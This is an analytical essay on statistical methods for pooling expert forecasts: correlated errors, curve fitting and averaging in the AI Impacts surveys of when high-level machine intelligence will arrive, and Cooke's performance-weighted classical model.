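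Weather records give a baseline for rain in Phoenix, and Metaculus has hundreds of resolved questions on which to test one. For a unique event such as the arrival of machines that can do all human work, someone must first decide which past events count as similar. The share of new technologies that have wiped out humanity is zero, but the rate at which more capable species have displaced less capable ones is much higher. Neither figure shows what the experts believed before they looked at the evidence. An organiser also cannot choose the baseline that would have worked best in the past, because the event has not happened before.

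A commenter on Sevilla's post suggested two substitutes, the pooled answer from an earlier round of the same question or that of people who have practised giving calibrated probabilities but know little about the subject. Both would be better than an arbitrary 50%, but they replace the missing record with more opinions. For surveys of AI researchers, it is safer to publish the pooled figure without extremizing it and to show how different baselines would change it.

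### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Extremizing makes sense if experts move away from the baseline because they have evidence, but if they move because they have all made the same mistake, extremizing makes the mistake larger. The partial-information model excludes this problem because in it every forecaster is calibrated. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects of pooling into bias, information and noise. Averaging reduces noise, the random errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that everyone shares.

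Panels in which the errors are partly shared fall between these extremes. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, each expert's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *ρ*. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are *n* variances of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

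[*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets disappears and the first stays. With *m* independent experts the variance would be *σ*²/*m*, so the panel is worth

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. For the 1,580 respondents in the December 2024 survey and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,580/474.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,580 experts |
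|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

No panel, however large, can be equivalent to more than 1/*ρ* independent experts. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but even with a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, 1,580 experts are equivalent to only 94 independent ones.

If the errors in researchers' forecasts of an arrival date have a standard deviation of 20 years, the average of 1,580 independent forecasts would typically be off by half a year. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be off by 11 years. A survey's published confidence interval doesn't reflect this shared error, because analysts calculate it from how much the answers differ, and a mistake that moves every answer ten years earlier doesn't change those differences.

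Adding more respondents of the same kind hardly improves the average. Doubling the panel to 3,160 would lower the variance of the average from 0.3004*σ*² to 0.3002*σ*². Adding one person whose errors are as large but unrelated to the panel's, and giving that person 23% of the weight, would lower it to 0.231*σ*². Such people are hard to find, and an organiser would have to be confident that the new person is as accurate as the existing respondents.

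The expression for *m* also appears in the work of Lichtendahl and colleagues, as the sum of the weights on equally informed experts, but their *ρ* is the correlation of what the experts know. The two correlations are easy to confuse. Experts who read the same accurate report have highly correlated opinions, so the pool needs little extremizing, but the report has not caused any error. If the report is wrong, they also share an error.

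### What AI researchers have in common

Experiments in the AI surveys have measured one kind of shared error, the effect of question wording. The two forms of the 2023 question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) produced answers 17 years apart because they were worded differently, so at least one form must have shifted a whole group's answers in the same direction.

Shared reading is a plausible source of correlation, but nobody knows how strong it is among AI researchers. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that real experts often have similar training and use similar models, though they do not discuss AI researchers. AI Impacts invites people who have all published at the same six venues, so they have probably read many of the same papers and seen the same benchmark results. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their pooled date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Thousands of them may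 have been reacting to the release of ChatGPT, which came out in between, but the surveys do not establish why the answers moved. If the release was a good reason to expect faster progress, the shared reaction made the forecasts more accurate.

Professional incentives could push researchers' estimates in the same direction. Researchers whose salaries or grants depend on enthusiasm for AI may find it easier to believe in rapid progress, and may prefer not to dwell on the risks. Researchers known for warning about AI have the opposite incentive. If a sample includes both groups, their errors partly cancel, but nobody has measured which incentive predominates. Surveys could start by comparing researchers with different sources of income, though a difference in their answers would not show which group is closer to the truth or whether money is the reason.

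Incentives can make forecasts differ more by encouraging exaggeration. The Good Judgment Project displayed the scores of its 20 best forecasters on a leaderboard, and Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar note that competition for rank may undo the incentive for honesty that the Brier score normally provides. A forecaster who believes 70%, like everyone else, cannot outrank the others by reporting 70%, but if she reports 95% and the event happens, she beats them. AI Impacts pays its respondents a flat $50 and does not rank them, so they have no such reason to exaggerate, but they also have no financial reason to think hard.

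Copying does the most damage when organisers mistake it for independent agreement. If one expert has a clue that justifies 70% and four others repeat her figure, the right answer is still 70%. Treating the five forecasts as five separate clues would give 98.6%. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so many of the others may have repeated figures they had heard from colleagues or in the news, though this is a guess. Respondents disagreed too widely to have all copied one source, but they could have copied several.

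Survey organisers could measure part of this effect by showing a random half of the respondents the previous survey's median before they answer, and seeing how far their forecasts move toward it. They could also ask everyone which published forecasts they already knew. To estimate how correlated the errors are, they would need the same people to answer many short-term questions about AI and then, once the answers are known, check whether respondents tend to be wrong in the same direction. Even then, they would have to assume that errors about next year's benchmark scores are as correlated as errors about the middle of the century.

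## From individual answers to an AI timeline

In the 2023 survey, each researcher gave three numbers to describe when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might arrive. Grace and colleagues turned each set of three into a full cumulative distribution and averaged the 1,714 curves. The average gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The respondents had no part in the decisions behind these steps, and some of those decisions matter far more than others.

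### Fitting a curve to three answers

Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions. To learn what she would say about any other year, the analysts have to fill in the gaps between her three points. They used a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail on the right. The chance that HLMI arrives close to *t* years after the survey is proportional to

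*t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

The scale *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles every date. The shape *k* sets how the dates are spaced relative to one another. If *F*(*t*) is the total probability up to year *t*, a computer tries different values of *k* and *θ* and keeps the pair that makes this sum smallest:

(*F*(5) − 0.1)² + (*F*(20) − 0.5)² + (*F*(50) − 0.9)²

For this respondent, the best pair is a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. The curve gives 9.5%, 50.5% and 89.5% at her three dates, each half a percentage point from her answer. It also gives a probability for every other year, such as 24% within 10 years, 59% within 24 years (by 2047) and 70% within 30.

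Changing a gamma curve's scale multiplies all its dates by the same factor, so the ratios between dates depend only on its shape. The expert's 50% date is four times her 10% date, which requires a shape of about 1.52. A gamma curve with that shape reaches 90% at about 2.6 times its 50% date, or after 52.5 years. She said 50 years, so no gamma curve fits all three of her answers exactly, though one comes close. With two adjustable numbers, the analysts can always match two sensible answers, but the third fits only if it happens to lie on the same curve.

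Now suppose another respondent gives the same first two answers but puts the 90% date at 200 years. The curve through the first two points gives HLMI a chance of more than 99.99% within 200 years. Because the curve can never go above 100%, it overshoots the third answer by at most 0.1, which adds at most 0.01 to the sum of squares. Any gamma curve that came much closer to the third answer would miss the first two by more, so the third answer has almost no effect on the fit. The analysts therefore record a chance of less than one in 10,000 that HLMI will take longer than 200 years, when the respondent's answer was one in ten.

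Adamczewski found cases where the fitted curve was far from the respondent's actual answers. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The typical fit was acceptable, but he informally estimated that more than 15% were extremely poor. The worst fits always missed the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one.

He recommends a different measure of error, the log loss, which for an answer *p* and a fitted value *q* is

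−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

If *p* is 0.9, this grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, so the computer can no longer fit one answer badly with only a small penalty. He also replaced the gamma distribution with flexible interpolated curves that pass through all three points. Grace and colleagues had never explained why they chose the gamma, and he knew of no strong argument for it or any other family.

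Neither adjustment changed the pooled result much, and Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why. Part of the reason must be that averaging dilutes the errors. If 15% of the curves are ten percentage points too high in some year and the rest are right, the average is only 1.5 points too high.

The choice of curve affects the later dates on the pooled curve more than the 50% date, because the later dates depend more on extrapolating beyond respondents' last answers. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, the longest period in the fixed-years form, has given no opinion about later dates. A fitted curve with a shape of 1 reaches 90% after 133 years, while one with a shape of 1.5 reaches it after 106. Every gamma curve also approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a person who suspects that HLMI will never arrive.

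Analysts could avoid all this by reporting only the raw answers, but they could not combine the two question forms, because one asks for years and the other for probabilities. They would also find it harder to compare survey rounds, because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each one.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every respondent has a curve, the analysts can average the curves vertically or horizontally. Vertical averaging means averaging everyone's probabilities for a given year. If our first respondent's curve gives 59% by 2047 and two others give 90% and 5%, the mean is 51%. Grace and colleagues did this for every year and reported the year when the mean reached 50%.

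Horizontal averaging fixes a probability and averages the years at which people's forecasts reach it. The ordinary mean is useless here because answers have no upper limit. In 2023, the median number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was 50, and the mean was about 457,000. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median number of years until a 50% chance was 70, and the mean was 784,000. About 390 people answered this version of the FAOL question, so a single answer of 300 million years could produce a mean that large.

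The median avoids the problem, and it gives the same result whether one pools probabilities or dates. Adamczewski observed this without a proof, but it follows from counting if the number of respondents is odd and their curves rise steadily. A person's curve has reached 50% by 2060 exactly when that person's 50% date is 2060 or earlier. If most people meet one condition, most meet the other, so the median probability for 2060 is at least 50% exactly when the median 50% date is 2060 or earlier. The same holds for any other year and probability.

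Dissenters affect the mean more than the median. If a quarter of respondents think an event will never happen and everyone else becomes certain of it, the mean probability stops at 75%, while the median reaches 100%. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it for every milestone he plotted. The median curve therefore looks more confident, because its probability is concentrated in fewer decades.

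For FAOL, Adamczewski looked at individual curves for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The mean reaches 50% in about 2110, but few researchers hold a view close to that. The median is no better as a summary of such a group, since it jumps from one cluster toward the other as the balance shifts. The HLMI answers were skewed but did not form two clusters.

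Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which he finds attractive in theory if extreme forecasts deserve to be taken at face value. He could not use it because the method fails if even one probability is exactly 0 or 1, and in almost every year many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds them. The rounding is worse near 1 because computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1, so 10⁻¹⁸ is kept but 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ becomes exactly 1. Better software could fix the rounding, but many respondents also entered 0% or 100% themselves.

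A common repair is to winsorize the answers, replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Adamczewski rejected this for a headline result because the choice of limits changes the answer enormously. In an informal comparison, however, he found that the ordinary mean of the survey's curves roughly matches the geometric mean of odds winsorized at 10% and 90%. Someone who prefers the geometric rule in principle could therefore defend the ordinary mean only by distrusting every probability outside that range, which would be strange in a survey that asks people when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

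### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski's preferred version combines the HLMI and FAOL answers and takes the median of the flexible curves. Because more people had answered about HLMI, he drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until the two questions had equal weight. The table compares his result with those he got by rerunning the original method.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
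|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun reproduced the published 2047 for HLMI but gave 2110 for FAOL instead of the original paper's 2116. Small discrepancies are unsurprising, because the earlier analysis depended on running a set of notebooks by hand in an order nobody had written down. The new code is public, and the December 2024 post announcing it, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, invites readers to try their own analyses.

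The new method gives a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the original date of 2047 for HLMI. Almost all of that difference comes from adding the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski applied the median and the flexible curves to each question separately, he got 50% dates very similar to the original ones. Switching from the mean to the median mainly affects the ends of the curve. The combined forecast takes 30 years to rise from 50% to 80%, compared with 63 years for HLMI and more than 700 for FAOL under the original method. This is partly because the median gives no extra weight to the people who expect the longest delays.

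He rated both the importance of each change and his confidence that it was an improvement.

| Change | Importance | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of responses | High, for readers' understanding | Very high |
| Combine HLMI and FAOL | High, for readers' understanding | Moderate |
| Use the median instead of the mean | High, for the numbers | Very low |
| Use flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal, for the numbers | High |

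The technical flaw he is most confident about fixing hardly affects the results. He chose the median mainly because it conveniently gives the same answer in both directions. A planner who thinks any of the respondents might be right should use the mean, because it takes the minority's slow forecasts into account. The median is better for describing the middle of the profession, as long as opinions cluster around a middle.

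### The published dates, round by round

These are the dates at which the pooled chance of HLMI reached 50% in each AI Impacts survey.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. Both dates probably come from the same result, since Grace and colleagues also report it as 37 years, and 37 years from 2022 is 2059. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the survey ran from June to August, so counting from the middle of the year could easily push the date into 2060. A one-year difference between rounds is best treated as rounding.

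The headline HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, which hides larger changes in opinion. The FAOL date moved more than 25 years later over the same period. Of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecasts in the following rounds and three had earlier ones.

The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be sampling error. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents to the fixed-probabilities form, using a method that limits the influence of extreme answers. They found that if opinion had not changed, a difference of that size would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. Differences in method cannot explain the shift either, because both rounds used gamma curves and a mean, and asked almost identical questions.

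The sample changed from authors at two venues to authors at six. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. By a rough calculation, if that 58% had still said 2060, the other 42% would have needed to average about 2029 to bring the pooled date down to 2047. That leaves a change in respondents' opinions as the main explanation, though a change in which invitees replied could have contributed.

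Short-term forecasts moved much less. The 50% dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Between the two rounds, the time remaining until HLMI shrank by more than a third. If the time remaining for a task expected in 2032 had shrunk in the same proportion, its date would have moved two or three years earlier. So researchers revised their forecasts for the distant goal more sharply than their forecasts for the nearer steps, which are easier to judge. They may have had good reason, for example if they concluded that the remaining steps would follow one another more quickly. But the general mood may also affect answers about distant events more. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

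The five-year shift in the 2024 round is harder to interpret because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, although the venues were the same six. Suppose nobody had changed their mind, and the whole shift came from losing a third of the people who would otherwise have replied. For the average to fall from 2047 to 2042, that third would have had to average 2057, 15 years later than those who stayed. Such strong selection seems unlikely, but it is possible because individual forecasts differ by decades. Weaker selection could account for a year or two of the shift.

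A change of method is less likely to have caused the shift. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds, but the code can also run the original method. Even a switch to the median would probably have changed the 50% date for HLMI only slightly, as it did with the 2023 answers. The shift is also in the same direction as in 2023, so a real change of opinion is the most plausible explanation, although the size of the change is uncertain.

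AI Impacts could narrow this down by inviting the 2023 respondents again and comparing each person's two answers. It could also weight every round to the same mix of regions, career stages and employers. Weighting by region would matter most, since the gap between respondents who studied in Asia and those who studied in North America appeared in each of the first three rounds.

### Reporting a timeline

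In the 2023 survey, the pooled chance that HLMI will have arrived by 2047 is 50%, and so is the chance that it will not have. "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" is therefore a poor summary. Groups with very different beliefs can also produce the same date. The pooled date could be 2047 if everyone were nearly sure that HLMI would arrive between 2045 and 2049, or if nearly half expected it by 2030, nearly half expected it after 2100, and a few expected it in between.

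For people who need to prepare for an early arrival, the 10% date matters more than the 50% date. The 10% date for HLMI moved from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the next, a shift of two years, while the 50% date moved forward by 13. A journalist could therefore describe the change between surveys as modest or dramatic, depending on which date she chose.

A single year is also easily quoted with the wrong definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, correctly reports that the 2023 survey's forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. But when discussing the gap between HLMI and FAOL, it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the wording of Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. The 2023 respondents were forecasting machines that do every task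 better and more cheaply than people. That standard is far harder to meet, so a reader of the review would think the respondents were more cautious about AI than they were.

Adamczewski urges people to give at least two points on the curve and never only the 50% date. In his short summary, experts think it unlikely (20%) that all tasks or occupations will be automatable by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. For an even shorter summary, he suggests saying that automation is most likely to become feasible between those years. That wording is risky because it omits the 20% chance of an earlier date and the 20% chance of a later one.

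His longer version also shows how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%, and by 2103 between 25% and 100%. A band that held 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, unlike the narrow confidence interval around the average in earlier charts. Some of this spread reflects which question people received, because the wording affects the answers so much. Showing the range for each question separately would be more accurate.

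Small changes of wording also help. The Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert gives a 50% probability that one software milestone will be reached in "2030 or earlier". This is harder to misread as a prediction for the year 2030 itself than "experts expect it in 2030".

In the October 2023 survey, researchers who had published at six leading AI venues forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave it a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Others, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 20% chance by 2051 and reached 50% only in the 2110s. Among those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, about seven in ten gave an answer between 4% and 75%. This last figure comes directly from respondents' answers, so it does not depend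 on any fitted curve or averaging rule.

A summary should include the month of the survey because opinions change quickly. When AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round in September 2026, the answers were 21 months old. The pooled date had moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were about 14 months apart. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought in December 2024 and may differ a lot from what they think now.

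## Giving some experts more weight than others

AI Impacts surveys give every researcher who responds equal weight in the pooled date, however well they forecast. If some experts forecast much better than others, an organiser can improve the pool by giving the better forecasters more weight, but must first identify them. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a procedure for this that he called the classical model. It tests the experts on questions whose answers the organiser can check.

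### Cooke's classical model, step by step

The organiser prepares the questions that matter, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt, and a list of seed questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the organiser knows them or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness. The 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

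Each expert gives three values for every question. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. Her values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true answers will fall into these intervals at about those rates over many seed questions.

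The calibration score measures how closely they do. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of the *N* true answers that fall into the four intervals, and let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The organiser calculates

*r* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + … + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The value of *r* is 0 when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities are right would get an *r* at least this large by chance. It is calculated from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 suggests that the mismatch isn't just bad luck.

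An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organiser takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at both ends. If the expert's four intervals take up shares *b*₁ to *b*₄ of this range, her information on that question is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*b*₁) + … + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*b*₄)

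Someone who spread her probability evenly over the whole range would score 0. Her information score is the average over the seed questions.

An expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets zero weight. Every other expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. The organiser scores the pooled forecast on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cutoff that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information scores. The organiser then uses the resulting weights in a linear pool to answer the questions of interest.

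### An example with two experts

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. One asks how many data centres a country will open next year. Ana's three values are 10, 40 and 70, and Ben's are 80, 95 and 110. Their values span 10 to 110, and extending that range by 10% at each end makes it 0 to 120. Ana's values split this range into intervals covering 1/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 5/12 of it, which gives her an information score of 0.40. Ben's values span half as wide a range as Ana's, and his score is 1.00. Assume these scores are also their averages over all ten questions.

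| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| *r* | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Weight | 77% | 23% |

Ana's 0.83 is the highest calibration score possible with ten questions, because ten answers can't divide exactly into 5% and 45% shares. Four of the ten answers fell outside Ben's 90% ranges.

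Suppose Ana gives a new technology a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years and Ben gives it 60%. The equal-weight average is 40%, and the performance-weighted average is 29%. If the organiser sets the cutoff above Ben's calibration score, Ben gets no weight and the result is 20%.

A few answers can change the weights a lot. If one more true answer had fallen below Ben's lowest value instead of just above it, his calibration score would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.014 and his weight from 23% to 4%. Calibration scores differ much more in real panels. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. The best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In about a third of these studies, the version of the model that practitioners use most gave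 the same forecast as a single expert.

### Do the weights beat a plain average?

Colson and Cooke scored the pooled forecasts on the seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and their combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times as high. This comparison favours performance weights because the same questions had been used to set them.

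Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, examined how well the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested them on the missing one. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

Cooke objected that leaving out one question at a time puts performance weights at a disadvantage. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their pool gives heads 50%. If the organiser leaves out one toss that landed tails, the remaining tosses make the first expert look four times as good as the second. The pool then gives heads 68% and tails, the result left out, only 32%. Leaving out any toss that landed heads likewise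 gives heads only 32%.

Cooke (2008), *Response to discussants*, instead divided the seed questions of 13 larger studies into halves and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. The two comparisons within a study involve the same experts, so it is safer to count studies. Performance weights won both halves in nine studies, one half in two, and neither in two.

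Colson and Cooke repeated the test more thoroughly. They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored both pools on the remaining 20%. For a study with ten seed questions, they tried all 45 ways of choosing eight and averaged the scores. In the most recent update, Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, including the original 33.

| Test on questions left out of the weighting | Studies | Studies in which performance weights won |
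|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% and 20% | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% and 20% | 49 | 42 |

If performance weights and equal weights were equally good, performance weights would score higher in 42 or more of the 49 studies about once in five million times. The combined score was typically 1.44 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights in the 33 studies, and 1.63 times as high in the 49. The gain varies widely between studies. In a study of errors by flight crews, performance weights scored 7.5 times as high as equal weights, and in one on the effectiveness of surgery they scored less than half as high.

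The gain from performance weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the left-out questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A planner who wants protection against surprises might reasonably prefer the equal-weight pool, which is wider and slightly better calibrated.

The combined score also doesn't measure how far a forecast is from the truth. To measure that, Cooke and colleagues compared the pools' medians with the common practice of averaging everyone's best guess. Pooling the full distributions with equal weights reduced the typical error by about 32%, and performance weights raised the reduction to about 39%. The weights came from the same questions used to measure the error, so their part of the gain is probably overstated. Most of the improvement comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling them.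 In the salmonella example, the average of the 48 middle estimates was 533, while both pooled distributions had medians close to 200.

Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that nobody should average experts' single best guesses, because a few guesses are so extreme that adding more experts can make the average worse. AI researchers' answers have the same problem, which is why the mean of their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was useless.

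Cooke and his collaborators produced most of this evidence, and other researchers' results are more mixed. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the test to 40. Colson and Cooke report that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from the published ones, and that only one program for such tests has matched the standard software exactly. McAndrew and colleagues conclude from older literature that advanced weighting schemes improve only marginally on equal weights. Winkler and Clemen write in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* (1992) that weights based on past accuracy tend to perform poorly in practice, partly because the estimates are unstable.

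A 2018 study of ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, illustrates the instability. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

But the experts' differences in skill are not just luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had one real person's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. If skill did not persist from one question to the next, the shuffled panels would score about the same as the real ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. This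 is good evidence that some people are reliably better at stating their uncertainty, at least on similar questions in the same study.

### Yes-or-no events

Nearly all of these tests involve quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that measuring skill takes far more seed questions when experts give probabilities of events. Each answer then reveals less about the expert, because an event either happens or doesn't, whereas an estimate of a quantity can be off by a little or a lot.

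Cooke distrusts the Brier score, the obvious basis for weighting experts, because a badly calibrated forecaster can score better than a perfectly calibrated one. In his 2008 reply to Clemen, he imagines two forecasters who each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as she says. For the second, it never rains when she gives a chance below 50% and always rains when she gives a higher one. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.17 and the second's is 0.08 (lower is better).

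Cooke treats this as a defect of the score. However, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be right to prefer the second forecaster. Her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern could correct her percentages. The calibration score suits an organiser who will use the probabilities as stated, for example to calculate an expected loss.

Hanea and colleagues looked for substitutes for seed questions in the experts' answers and behaviour. At a 2019 workshop, 25 researchers, most early in their careers, judged whether 25 published social science findings had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. They gave a best estimate with lower and upper bounds, discussed their reasons, and then revised their answers. Hanea and colleagues tried 21 ways of pooling the answers. Some gave more weight to people who set narrower ranges, changed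 their minds after discussion, gave more reasons, or used numbers like 63% instead of rounding to 65%.

The Brier scores of the 21 methods ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15, and the differences were not significant. Four of the five best methods took account of how wide people's ranges were. The plain average was among the worst on several measures. Extremizing that average did well here and on two sets of geopolitical forecasts, but Hanea and colleagues had tuned the strength of the extremizing to the known outcomes. They conclude that their results don't yet justify the extra effort of collecting more information from experts.

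### Weights without seed questions

An organiser can also choose people by their record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project selected about 2% of its participants as superforecasters, which, as Colson and Cooke note, amounts to giving the other 98% a weight of zero. The project won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, held from 2011 to 2015. It is unclear how much the selection contributed to the win, because the project also trained its forecasters and let them work in teams. Using tournament records to choose forecasters for other subjects assumes that skill carries over, and this tournament's questions were mostly about politics, economics and military affairs, typically with answers within 12 months.

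The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), needs no track record. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The organiser then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also predict many yes answers, because they expect most others to get it wrong. If the average prediction is 75% yes, then 35% say no when only 25% were expected to, so the method chooses "no", which is correct.

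The method assumes that people who know the answer also know that others don't. On questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. But these questions had answers that some people knew or could judge from experience. Nobody knows when HLMI will arrive, so such a survey could at most reveal useful evidence that only a minority has seen. For example, an employee of an AI company who has tested an unreleased system may give an early date and expect most researchers to give a later one. Someone with an eccentric theory would also expect most people to disagree, so the method can't distinguish that person from the employee.

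Weighting by self-rated expertise assumes that people can judge their own expertise. At the 2019 workshop, Hanea and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood each claim, and offered them a quiz on statistics and research methods. Quiz scores had a weak but statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Weighting participants by their quiz scores or their ratings did not clearly improve the pool.

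### Seed questions for AI

Many AI researchers have answered in nearly the format that Cooke uses, because the fixed-probabilities questions ask for the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. But the surveys lack seed questions, and adding ten would require each respondent to give 30 more numbers in a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes. Cooke and colleagues also advise against mailing questionnaires to large numbers of experts for this purpose, and prefer interviews or supervised meetings. The LEAP panel is better suited to Cooke's method, because its members answer repeatedly and the answers to some of its questions will soon be known.

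Seed questions could cover next year's best score on a particular benchmark, the price of a given amount of computing, or the share of firms that use AI for some task. The answers would probably show which experts give ranges that are too narrow, and an expert who is overconfident about next year may well be overconfident about 2045. But a 20-year forecast also depends on whether current methods will stop improving, whether investment will continue, and how hard the last few human skills will be to automate. A researcher can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending the recent trend, without understanding any of this. Nobody has yet tested whether accuracy on such questions predicts accuracy 20 years ahead.

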